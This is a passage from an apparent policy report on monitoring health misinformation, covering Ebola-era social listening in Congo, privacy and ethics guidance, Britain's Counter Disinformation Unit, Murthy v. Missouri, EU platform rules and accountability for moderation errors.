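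An automatic alert based on comment volume would have been misleading. Comments per day were 49% above the average of the previous four periods, and a 15% rise was enough to trigger an alert in EARS. Without the comments on Fayulu's statement, the increase would have been only 9%. The number of posts per day fell. Insecurity Insight had also started collecting comments from Facebook posts with at least 15 comments, down from 50, which may have added to the total.

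Insecurity Insight attributes the fall in the share of harmful comments, from about 5% to 2%, to this surge in political comments. The surge can explain only part of the fall. If the number of harmful comments had stayed at about 160, the share would still have been 3.7%, so the keywords must have matched fewer comments, roughly 90.

An analyst couldn't have discarded every comment about football, though. A week earlier, some commenters were claiming that the outbreak had been invented or exaggerated to keep Congo out of the World Cup, and one predicted that Ebola would end when the tournament did. Insecurity Insight warned that once Congo was out of the tournament, people who believed this could take a fall in cases as proof that the outbreak was staged, and continued cases as proof that the lie was continuing. To separate this denial from ordinary talk about football, a program would have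 to identify what each commenter was claiming.

### What field teams heard

Some of the most dangerous rumours barely appeared online. Mercy Corps' analysts reported that people in Mongbwalu, Rwampara, Nyankunde and Komanda were blaming the Hema or Nande communities, without any epidemiological basis, for bringing or spreading Ebola. Insecurity Insight included this finding in its briefing of 29 June because its own social media data showed it less clearly. In the 3,282 comments from 9–15 June, it had found almost nothing linking Ebola to an ethnic group.

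Online ethnic hatred in May had been aimed at different people. The first briefing classified about 15% of comments as hate speech or death wishes against ethnic groups, mainly Rwandans and Tutsi. Most of these comments appeared under news of Rwanda closing its border. An agency relying on that figure would have known about ethnic hostility, but not that Hema and Nande families were at risk. Mercy Corps recommended keeping ethnic identity out of all communication about Ebola and having leaders from different communities deliver messages together.

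There was a similar gap over burials. Insecurity Insight's *There is no Ebola in the Congo* (2026) reports that concerns about burials did not feature prominently on social media, but many families suspected that health workers were keeping bodies to traffic organs, according to The Standard. On 21 May, protesters in Rwampara set fire to isolation tents after hospital staff refused to hand over the body of a local footballer, whose parents insisted that he had died of typhoid. Six patients fled, though responders later found them all.

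Threats could also be hard to see online. In May aid workers reported threats to burn health centres in Butembo, but Insecurity Insight found none in public posts and suspected that they were spreading in closed groups. It still recommended preparing for an attack. Three weeks later armen men stormed a hospital in the city and abducted a woman and her six-year-old daughter, who had tested positive for Ebola. This wasn't the threatened arson, so it doesn't fully confirm the warning, but an agency that relied on public posts would have had no warning.

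Several things could explain these gaps. Of the 1,547 posts in the last period, 885 came from Kinshasa and only 146 from North Kivu. About 89% of posts were in French, but Insecurity Insight recommends using Swahili, Lingala and Nande to reach affected communities by radio. People may also be more careful about what they say in public than among neighbours.

Online data could also be misleading about how many people disbelieved in Ebola. ActionAid reported that one in three people at the epicentre did not believe Ebola was real, according to DevelopmentAid's *The second epidemic* (2026). Insecurity Insight put outright denial and conspiracy theories at 1% to 2% of comments in its last period. The figures are compatible because the first describes people near the outbreak and the second describes comments, mostly on posts about politics. But an agency that used the second figure to measure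 public belief would badly underestimate the problem.

Field reports have weaknesses too, because people may not tell aid workers what they really think of them, and teams can't easily reach villages where armed groups are fighting. Online monitoring also picked up things that field teams might have taken longer to notice. After the Rwampara attack, for example, it recorded the communications minister's post that no patient had fled, and then his correction.

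### How can people recover if there is no cure?

Officials told the public that this type of Ebola had no treatment, then announced that patients had recovered. From the start, monitoring picked up people asking how both could be true. WHO had recorded 3,512 recoveries by early December. Fluids and treatment of symptoms can keep a patient alive while the body fights the virus. But to people who hadn't heard this explanation, the announcements suggested that there was a secret cure or that the patients had never had Ebola.

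AIRA noted questions about recovery and supportive treatment in the first half of May. By 21 May, ICAO (2026), the UN's aviation agency, had published a briefing stating that early intensive supportive care could improve survival. The questions continued, and WHO AFRO's *AIRA Infodemic Trends Report 16–31 May 2026* (2026) called for clearer explanations of recovery, treatment and burials.

Insecurity Insight compared online comments with radio broadcasts from the week of 9–15 June. Commenters often asked the question, but only one or two news items answered it. In one, a representative of Médecins Sans Frontières explained supportive care. Insecurity Insight's briefing, published on 19 June, recommended that radio stations explain recovery more fully in local languages. Community Engagement Hub's *Viral Hemorrhagic Diseases* lists a set of questions and answers covering treatment, which the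 Red Cross published on 17 June.

The next briefing says that radio was giving direct answers on recovery and burial. In one broadcast, an Ebola survivor said she had once believed the disease didn't exist. The recommendation probably didn't prompt these answers, since the clips came from 15–22 June and many of them would have aired before it was published. The mix of stations had also changed. Radio CONAFOD, which ran a dedicated health programme, supplied 25% of the clips in the first week and 45% of the 508 in the second.

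Commenters were still asking the question that week, and Insecurity Insight described it as "a genuine information void". Monitoring had found the question early, and the correct answer was available within a week of the outbreak's confirmation, but getting it to people in a language and from a source they trusted took much longer. There is no evidence of what the published and broadcast answers achieved. None of the briefings measured whether the broadcasts helped listeners understand recovery or made them more willing to seek care.

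Others responded without waiting for monitoring data. Kabumba and Adetayo describe how Vérité Johnson, a journalist at a station in Bunia, Ituri's capital, started a radio programme to answer rumours. The Congolese authorities launched an online campaign against mistrust in June, according to allAfrica's *Congo-Kinshasa* (2026). Radio was probably the better choice for rumours that spread mainly by word of mouth.

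### History or misinformation?

Some critics think monitoring and correcting rumours misses the main problem. In *Ebola Outbreak - a Crisis of History, Not Misinformation* (allAfrica, 2026), Sriram Shamasunder accepts that the rumours are false but argues that people have good reasons to find them plausible. Communities in eastern Congo have lived through decades of violence and neglect. They got little help when their children had malaria, and then watched outsiders arrive to fight a single disease. In his view, responding to an arson attack with more health education wrongly assumes that people are resisting because they don't understand Ebola.

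The essay draws on experience in Guinea during the West African epidemic, where responders sent anthropologists to listen to communities and redesigned burials with their help. Enough people then cooperated, including some who may still have doubted that Ebola was real. If that account is right, a response can succeed without correcting every false belief.

Insecurity Insight's keyword estimate counts "Ebola business" as a harmful narrative, so it may group people who complain about corruption with people who say that the virus doesn't exist. SSHAP's *Recommendations* (2026), a review of social science research on Ebola, describes the phrase as a criticism of the billion-dollar response to the 2018–2020 outbreak, which brought inflated rents, kickbacks for jobs and political side payments. Someone who says that officials profit from Ebola may be generalising from what they saw then.

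Responders reply that false claims can lead to deaths whatever their origin. *Putting Communities and Trust at the Centre of Outbreak Control*, by Ramalingam, Moran and colleagues at the Red Cross, WHO and UNICEF (2026), treats trust and harmful information as parts of the same problem. It points out that with no vaccine, the response depends on people choosing to seek care and cooperate. WHO's representative in Kenya, Neema Rusibamayila Kimambo, said in October that information helps determine whether people seek care early and whether contacts come forward (Xinhua, *WHO, Africa CDC urge coordinated action against misinformation undermining Ebola response*, 2026).

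On 19 June, residents in the city of Beni threw stones at two health workers who had come to disinfect a dead person's home, and beat them with sticks. They reportedly accused the workers of inventing the disease for money. The accusation was false and put lives at risk, but it was easier to believe in a region where people had seen others profit from the previous response.

The two positions differ less in practice than they appear to. The SSHAP review emphasises history but also recommends tracking rumours about experimental vaccines and treatments from the start. Responders can't undo decades of neglect before a family decides whether to open a coffin, so they still need to explain the danger, but they can change how they treat that family. The review cites evidence from 2018–2020 that timely, successful safe burials reduced new cases by 7% to 40%, and recommends negotiating burials locally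 with families and trusted leaders.

The disagreement matters most for how agencies use monitoring results. In the comments from 9–15 June, the most common concrete demand was to pay health workers, who had reportedly gone five or six months without wages. Addressing that complaint is a job for the government rather than fact-checkers.

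## Privacy, legal limits and accountability

The Congolese Facebook users who complained about unpaid health workers in June 2026 probably didn't expect a research group in Switzerland to classify their comments. Anyone could read the comments, but software can also store them indefinitely, link them to the same person's other posts, and infer things that the person never disclosed.

### Why public posts still raise privacy questions

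Researchers rarely ask people for permission to analyse their public posts. Xin and colleagues, who had LLMs rewrite replies to the CDC, did not seek consent because the tweets were public. Their university exempted the study from full ethics review, and they withheld usernames. *Summarizing Online Patient Conversations Using Generative Language Models* (2025) gives a longer defence under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), arguing that patients had chosen to publish the posts, that the analysis could improve their care, and that a survey would have burdened them more. The researchers removed names, addresses and telephone numbers but accept that the posts were still personal data.

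*Social Media as a Tool for Public Health* (2026) argues that people have reasonable expectations about who will read their posts, even public ones. Someone who mentions a symptom to friends may not mind if a stranger sees it but may object strongly if an agency adds it to a profile.

Asking everyone for consent would be impractical when an agency reviews more than a million items a week. It would also bias the results, because people who distrust the agency, whose worries it most needs to hear, would refuse most often.

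Removing a username doesn't hide the author of an exact quotation, since anyone can paste the words into a search engine. Paraphrasing helps, but a description such as "a midwife in Beni who lost two patients in June" may still fit only one person.

Software can also infer users' traits. WHO's EARS platform guessed their gender, which is fairly harmless. *Sentiment analysis in public health* (2025) describes programs that predict depression from Weibo posts and look for signs of suicidal thinking on Reddit. A program that inferred pregnancy could expose some secret pregnancies. It could also be wrong about most of the people it flagged, because few users are pregnant at any one time.

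In August 2022 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that data indirectly revealing a sensitive trait must receive the same protection as data that state it directly. The GDPR relaxes that protection for information that people have "manifestly made public", but this exception may not cover what a program infers from their posts.

### What aggregation, deletion and access limits achieve

Agencies can reduce these risks by publishing totals instead of posts, but small totals can still identify people. Suppose an agency counts posts from four villages about hiding a sick relative and finds 31, 14, 9 and 3. It withholds the 3 because that count could point to particular families. If it also publishes the district total of 57, anyone can subtract the other three counts and recover the missing figure. To prevent this, the agency would have to withhold a second count or round the total. Totals also don't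 protect a group's reputation, and a whole village may suffer if it is known for hiding patients.

Deleting collected posts limits what a hacker, the police or a later government can obtain. An agency that only wants to track a rumour's growth can keep weekly counts and delete the text. But it then can't retest its classifier on the old posts or show a complainant what it recorded and why.

Access limits restrict who can search the stored posts, ideally with a record of every search. They protect people better from a curious employee than from a government minister, who may be able to change the rules.

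### WHO's ethics guidance

In April 2025 WHO launched *Social listening in infodemic management for public health emergencies: guidance on ethical considerations*. It is for governments, organisations and individuals who practise social listening before, during or after an emergency. The launch announcement, HIFA's *WHO EPI-WIN* (2025), lists the main risks as privacy breaches, misuse of data, harm to vulnerable people and loss of trust in health institutions. The guidance sets out substantive principles (the values an agency should protect) and procedural principles (ways of protecting them), and proposes actions for putting both into practice.

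One substantive principle is *epistemic justice*, or fairness in whose knowledge counts. *The WHO Pandemic Agreement's Missing Epistemic Architectures* (Ho and Caals, 2025) gives an example from New South Wales in 2021, where prejudices about class, sex or race sometimes led contact tracers to disbelieve people's accounts of how they had caught COVID-19. A monitoring team could make a similar mistake by filing a true complaint about a clinic under "rumours".

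*Ethical Considerations in Infodemic Management* (Germani, Spitale and colleagues, 2024) reviews 103 publications, and WHO's expert group drew on it. The reviewed literature favours informed consent wherever possible, and "active" listening, in which an agency talks to people, over "passive" collection of what they post. It accepts passive collection when an emergency requires it, if the agency anonymises the data and keeps them secure. Agencies should collect only what is necessary and proportionate, explain publicly what they are doing, and include people whom online data miss. They should never use social listening to track dissent or control the population.

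Germani and colleagues found that 28 of the 103 publications identified surveillance and social listening as an ethical issue, but only one raised the lack of independent oversight. Research on automated tools has a similar gap. Only 18 of the 63 studies in Cianciulli and colleagues' review of digital tools against misinformation addressed ethics.

In a 2026 commentary in *BMJ Public Health*, several of the same ethicists and WHO staff argue that safeguards make social listening more effective, because people who see it as surveillance may stop trusting and following health advice. According to the University of Zurich's summary, *New publication in BMJ Public Health*, their principles are that agencies should be open about data, involve affected communities, allow for unequal vulnerability, have people oversee AI analysis, and invest in education. The commentary accepts that restricting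 content may be necessary in an acute crisis.

The claim that ethics and effectiveness go together is plausible but has been tested little. Only five of the publications that Germani and colleagues reviewed were experiments. Ethics and effectiveness can also conflict, since people may speak more freely when they don't know that an agency is listening, and secret monitoring damages trust only if somebody reveals it. An agency therefore needs a reason to respect privacy that doesn't depend on whether doing so raises vaccination rates.

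The guidance isn't legally binding. WHO also publishes benchmarks that countries can use to plan their capacity, and WHO's *Infodemic Management* has five levels. The second level includes producing social listening reports, and the fifth includes discussing how to protect freedom of speech, so a country could monitor its citizens for years before having that discussion.

Doan (2025), in *Social Listening and its Issues*, argues that WHO's descriptions of social listening are inconsistent and combine listening with nudging people towards a preferred behaviour. Vietnam shows how a government can use that combination. It has monitoring software intended to help "manage" public opinion and follow "hostile" users. During the pandemic, the authorities knew that people were calling for looser restrictions, and state television described "living with COVID-19" as the rhetoric of rebels. WHO can't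 stop a government from doing this and calling it public health. Doan proposes treating social listening like other precautionary measures, with a risk assessment beforehand, limits in proportion to the danger, and an end date.

### Britain's Counter Disinformation Unit

The British government set up a team to counter disinformation in 2019, initially for periods such as elections, and reactivated it on 5 March 2020 for COVID-19. It later became the permanent Counter Disinformation Unit (CDU). Susannah Storey, the senior official responsible for it, described its work in a witness statement to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (Storey, 2025). She said that up to about 50 people from several departments worked on the problem at its peak. The unit or its contractor searched public posts, and staff checked new claims against sources such as National Health Service guidance, the BBC and the fact-checking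 charity Full Fact. If a post seemed to break a platform's rules, staff could refer it to the platform through a priority channel, and the platform decided what to do.

In January 2023 the civil liberties group Big Brother Watch published *Ministry of Truth*, a report on the CDU and similar units. It relied on freedom of information requests and on records that dozens of public figures had requested about themselves (Big Brother Watch, *Inside Whitehall's Ministry of Truth*, 2023). The group's director, Silkie Carlo, told the inquiry that the units had routinely recorded lawful and truthful speech (Carlo, 2026). The Law Gazette reports that the units flagged posts by Lord Sumption, a former Supreme Court judge.

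A contractor also flagged Alexandre de Figueiredo over an argument about the mass vaccination of children, according to Reaction's *Britain exposed as surveillance state*. De Figueiredo studies vaccine confidence and helped run the 2020 experiment in which misinformation reduced people's willingness to accept a COVID-19 vaccine. Timandra Harkness notes that the investigation also found contracts with firms that use AI to detect harmful content. It is unclear how many of the flags came from software.

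The UK government replied in June 2023 with its *Fact Sheet on the CDU and RRU*. It stated that the CDU had "never" monitored individuals, did not monitor political debate, and referred a post to a platform only if it posed a demonstrable risk and appeared to break the platform's rules. Its examples included claims that bleach cures COVID-19 and calls to burn down 5G masts. Storey adds that the unit banned staff from referring posts by journalists or members of parliament, and that its remit did not cover damage to the government's political agenda.

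The two accounts conflict less than they seem to, because each side means something different by monitoring individuals. A team that searches for "vaccine" and "children", but never for a person's name, can still store a named academic's post in a report on disinformation. In an answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Question to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology*, a minister accepted that the material might incidentally include names and social media handles. The ban on referring journalists' posts to platforms also didn't prevent the unit from recording them. But the government's claim that it did not monitor political debate is hard to reconcile with Big Brother Watch's *Government’s secret counter-disinformation policies revealed*, which reports that "disinformation reports" included criticism of government policies and individual ministers.

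Oversight of the CDU was weak. The unit answered to ministers, who received weekly updates for much of the pandemic, and had to obey data protection law, but no regulator was specifically responsible for it. It began combining its existing rules into a single compliance policy in autumn 2021 and finished in March 2023, two months after *Ministry of Truth* appeared. In December 2022, Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee complained that the government refused to let the committee oversee the unit.

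*Module 4 Report* (Hallett, 2026), the inquiry's report on vaccines, was published that April. According to *Covid Inquiry 'endorsed state-backed surveillance of lockdown critics'* (Starkey, 2026), the inquiry found the CDU's work "lawful, necessary and proportionate". People whose posts the unit had tracked called that conclusion "chilling", and Big Brother Watch complains that the inquiry buried its evidence. Even if the inquiry was right about the law, ministers are poorly placed to judge whether their own staff have mistaken criticism of them for disinformation.

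The unit is now called the National Security Online Information Team. Global Government Forum's *UK minister defends government’s rebranded Counter Disinformation Unit* reports that a minister told Parliament the government would have concerns about regular public reporting on the team's work because it could help hostile actors. That is a fair reason to keep some details of foreign operations secret, but a much weaker one for withholding how many posts by British citizens the team records.

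### Murthy v. Missouri

In the United States, a similar dispute reached the Supreme Court. Missouri, Louisiana and five social media users argued that federal officials had pressed platforms to suppress posts about COVID-19 and elections. Two of the users, Jay Bhattacharya and Martin Kulldorff, were prominent scientific critics of lockdowns. The First Amendment restricts the government but doesn't stop a private company from deleting posts, so the users had to link the deletions to officials. A district judge sided with them in July 2023 and barred many kinds of contact between agencies and platforms, but an appeals court narrowed the order.

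On 26 June 2024 the Supreme Court reversed that decision by six votes to three, without ruling on whether officials had violated the First Amendment. It held that the plaintiffs lacked *standing*, the right to bring the case. To get an order restraining officials in future, they had to show that they were likely to suffer further harm, that the officials they were suing would cause it, and that the order would prevent it.

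The causal link was the weakest part of the plaintiffs' case. Platforms had their own reasons to restrict false health claims and had begun to do so before many of the contacts took place, so even if Facebook removed a post soon after an official complained, it might have removed it anyway. Jill Hines, a health activist, had the strongest evidence of a connection, but officials' contacts with platforms had declined by the time she sued, so the majority saw little risk that officials would cause further restrictions on her posts.

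Justice Samuel Alito, dissenting, thought that Hines had shown enough and that officials had coerced Facebook. He warned that the ruling would let officials get away with coercion if they were sophisticated about it.

The law on coercion is fairly clear. In *NRA v. Vullo*, a month earlier, the Court had unanimously held that officials may try to persuade a company but may not threaten it in order to punish or suppress someone's speech. An official could therefore tell a platform that methanol is poisonous, but could not threaten it with a tax investigation if it left the post up. Many real exchanges fall between these two examples, especially when the official works for a government that regulates the company.

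In August 2024 Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote to Congress that senior officials had "repeatedly pressured" the company over COVID-19 content, including humour and satire. He called the pressure wrong but said Meta had made its own decisions about the content. In November an appeals court dismissed a similar suit by Robert F. Kennedy Jr., again for lack of standing. On 20 January 2025 President Trump ordered federal employees not to take part in unconstitutional censorship and told the attorney general to investigate what the previous administration had done.

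An episode in September 2025 strengthens the case for limiting officials' power over what platforms remove. The White House promoted a link between acetaminophen and autism, and doctors corrected it online. If officials had been able to have "misinformation" removed, they could have used that power against the doctors. But rules that make officials afraid to contact platforms are also harmful, because a health agency may be the first to know that a fake cure has poisoned people and might not warn the platforms.

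### What the EU requires of large platforms

The EU's Digital Services Act mainly regulates how platforms deal with false health claims, most of which remain lawful. Very large platforms must assess each year whether their services create systemic risks, including to public health, and take reasonable steps to reduce them. For example, a platform might change a recommendation system that keeps showing miracle cures to people with cancer. The Commission can fine a platform up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover for breaking the rules.

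During a serious threat to public health, the Commission can also require platforms to assess how their services contribute to the crisis and to respond. National regulators must first recommend the requirement, which can last up to three months and be extended once by up to three more. Platforms choose the specific measures.

Civil libertarians worry that "systemic risk" is so vague, and the fines so large, that platforms will delete lawful posts to be safe. The act partly addresses this by counting damage to freedom of expression as a systemic risk, so a platform that deletes too much can also be in breach. But regulators may find it easier to notice a notorious rumour than thousands of wrongly deleted posts. Supporters can reply that platforms already decide what billions of people see, and would do so with even less scrutiny without these duties.

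### The health treaties

The International Health Regulations are binding rules on how countries prepare for and report outbreaks. Amendments that took effect on 19 September 2025 added a reference to misinformation, so the core capacities that countries must develop now include "risk communication, including addressing misinformation and disinformation". The regulations don't define either term or tell countries to remove posts, and they already required governments to respect human rights and fundamental freedoms. A ministry could meet the new misinformation requirement with a good telephone helpline, but an authoritarian government could use it as a pretext for censorship.

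The WHO Pandemic Agreement, which the World Health Assembly adopted on 20 May 2025, contains even less on the subject. Ho and Caals compare it with a 2023 draft, which had an article under which countries would "combat the infodemic" through measures including regular social listening and education. In the final agreement, misinformation appears only in the preamble, which recommends preventing it by building trust and sharing information promptly.

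The delegations approved the main provisions by 124 votes to none, with 11 abstentions. The agreement can open for signature only after countries adopt an annex on sharing pathogens and the benefits of research on them, and it then needs 60 ratifications. Ho and Caals want a further annex or protocol on how countries should handle infodemics fairly. This would give agencies clearer limits than a single phrase in the regulations does, but countries that dropped the 2023 article may not want to negotiate another.

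### The US retreat

The United States rejected the amended health regulations in July 2025. Kennedy, by then health secretary, said they opened the door to "narrative management, propaganda, and censorship" of the kind seen during the pandemic. The amendments give WHO no power to censor, so the objection is about what national governments might do with them. That concern has some basis in the experience of Britain and Vietnam. The United States left WHO in January 2026.

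The US government has also stopped funding much of the research. In March 2025 the National Institutes of Health began cancelling grants for studies of why people hesitate to get vaccinated. In April the National Science Foundation announced that it would not support research on combating misinformation if that research could be used to infringe Americans' freedom of speech, and cancelled existing grants. The State Department closed its office for countering foreign disinformation the same month. Bhattacharya, one of the plaintiffs in *Murthy*, became director of the National Institutes of Health that spring.

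Supporters of the cuts to misinformation research argue that taxpayers shouldn't pay for work that helps officials or platforms decide which opinions to suppress. Some projects did develop tools that a censor could use. But this research also measures how often such tools flag harmless posts, and a study of why parents hesitate to vaccinate their children may find a practical obstacle, such as a clinic that is closed on Saturdays. Without this research, governments and platforms can still monitor people and remove posts, but outsiders will know less about their mistakes.

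The dispute has extended to Europe. In December 2025 the State Department barred five Europeans from the United States, accusing them of pressing American platforms to censor Americans. One was Thierry Breton, a former EU commissioner who had championed the Digital Services Act. The others worked for organisations that campaign against online hate or disinformation. The US government says it aims to protect free speech, but barring people for their campaigning may itself discourage speech.

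### Who is responsible for a mistake

In November 2021 the medical journal *The BMJ* published an investigation into poor practices at a company that ran some of the sites in Pfizer's COVID-19 vaccine trial. Lead Stories, a fact-checker working for Facebook, rated the article as missing context, and Facebook attached warnings to it. The journal's editors called the check "inaccurate, incompetent and irresponsible". Lead Stories stood by it, arguing that people were sharing the article as evidence that the vaccine was unsafe, which the article hadn't shown. Under Facebook's rules, publishers who disputed a rating had to appeal to the fact-checker that had made it. Because Lead Stories had rated the article but Facebook had chosen the penalty, each could hold the other responsible for the warnings.

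Automation can add two more parties. Suppose a vendor's classifier flags a midwife's accurate post about changes to periods after vaccination. A health agency forwards the post to a platform without reading it closely. The platform's software matches it to the claim that vaccination causes infertility, which a fact-checker has rightly rated false, and hides it. The fact-checker did nothing wrong. The vendor is responsible for honestly reporting how often its classifier makes such mistakes, and the agency is responsible for forwarding the post without checking it. The platform bears the most responsibility for the harm to the midwife because it made the false match and hid the post.

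The midwife's legal position depends on where the platform and agency are. In the EU, the platform has to explain its decision and consider an appeal. In the United States, the platform is generally free to hide the post, and under *Murthy v. Missouri* the midwife would have to trace the harm to the agency before a court would consider whether the agency acted unlawfully.

A dangerous rumour can spread undetected even if nobody decided to ignore it. Suppose a video in Lingala claims that methanol cures a disease. The vendor tested its monitoring program only in French and English, the health agency never asked about Lingala, the platform has few moderators who speak it, and the local fact-checker has no funding. The agency is probably most to blame for the gap in monitoring, because it knows which languages the population speaks and chose the program. The platform is more responsible for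 the rumour's reach if its software kept recommending the video.

People who drink methanol because of a false cure claim online would usually have little legal recourse against the platform that hosted it. US law mostly protects platforms from liability for users' posts. EU law protects a platform from liability for unlawful content until the platform knows about it, and a false claim about a cure may not be unlawful.

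Checking only whether a claim was true or false can miss a mistake in how it was handled. In late 2019 Li Wenliang, a doctor in Wuhan, told former classmates in a private chat group that seven cases of SARS had been confirmed. Police reprimanded him for spreading false information. Doan points out that the message was inaccurate, since the disease was COVID-19. An auditor who asked only whether the claim was false would have found no error in the police's decision, even though Li had given an early warning of a pandemic.

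### Error rates, logs, appeals and audits

The EU requires large platforms to adopt some form of all four remedies. Health agencies face far fewer requirements, at least under rules written for rumour monitoring.

| Remedy | Large platforms in the EU | Health agencies |
|---|---|---|
| Published error rates | Required for automated moderation, by language | Voluntary and uncommon |
| Logs | Reasons for each restriction go to the user and a public database | Internal records, which people can request in some countries |
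| Appeals | To the platform, then to an independent body | Usually a general complaint to a data protection regulator or a court |
| Independent audit | Every year, at the platform's expense | No routine audit in most cases |

Publishing error rates by language could reveal gaps like the one that left the Lingala rumour undetected, but the EU rule covers only the EU's official languages. Platforms have some freedom in how they measure errors, so their figures may not be comparable. If a platform counts a removal as wrong only when it reverses the decision on appeal, discouraging appeals will make its software look more accurate. WHO published EARS's precision and recall for English and Spanish, which is more than most agencies have done.

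Appeals correct some mistaken removals. Meta told its Oversight Board, an outside body that reviews its moderation, that it had removed 27 million posts for COVID-19 misinformation between March 2020 and July 2022 and restored 1.3 million of them on appeal. That is about 5% of the removals, but it doesn't measure the error rate, because many people never appeal and the reviewers who handle appeals can also be wrong. In the EU, independent bodies can hear appeals, but they can't force a platform to restore a post.

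Appeals are also one-sided, because someone whose post is removed has a reason to complain, whereas people misled by a rumour that stayed up may never find out it was false. A platform that adjusted its moderation only in response to appeals would gradually remove fewer posts, including fewer dangerous ones, while one that reacted only to news reports of deaths would tend to remove more.

Logs are especially useful where a government is involved. In *Murthy*, the plaintiffs struggled to show which removals officials had caused. If an agency recorded every referral, with the claim, the evidence against it and the platform's response, a court could tell whether officials had warned a platform about poison or threatened it. The agency could publish the log after a few months, without the names of private individuals. Keeping such records is hard to reconcile with deleting data quickly, but deletion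 can also hide what a government has done. Public figures found their names in British government files only because the government had kept the files. An agency could delete most posts quickly but keep the ones it acted on in a separate archive that only reviewers can open.

The annual audits required by the EU's Digital Services Act mainly test whether a platform has followed the act's rules, and a platform can pass while making many wrong decisions about vaccine posts. The public database of restrictions doesn't include the posts themselves, so outsiders can't use it to check those decisions.

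An audit of an agency's referrals would take little work by comparison. If outside reviewers read 200 randomly chosen referrals and found that 10 should never have been sent, the estimated error rate would be 5%, give or take about three percentage points. At ten minutes per referral, one person could do the reading in less than a week. The reviewers should include people who opposed the government's policy as well as public health specialists, because the two groups are likely to notice different mistakes. They would also need to see a sample of the posts that the agency recorded but never referred, since most of the complaints about the British unit concern such posts.
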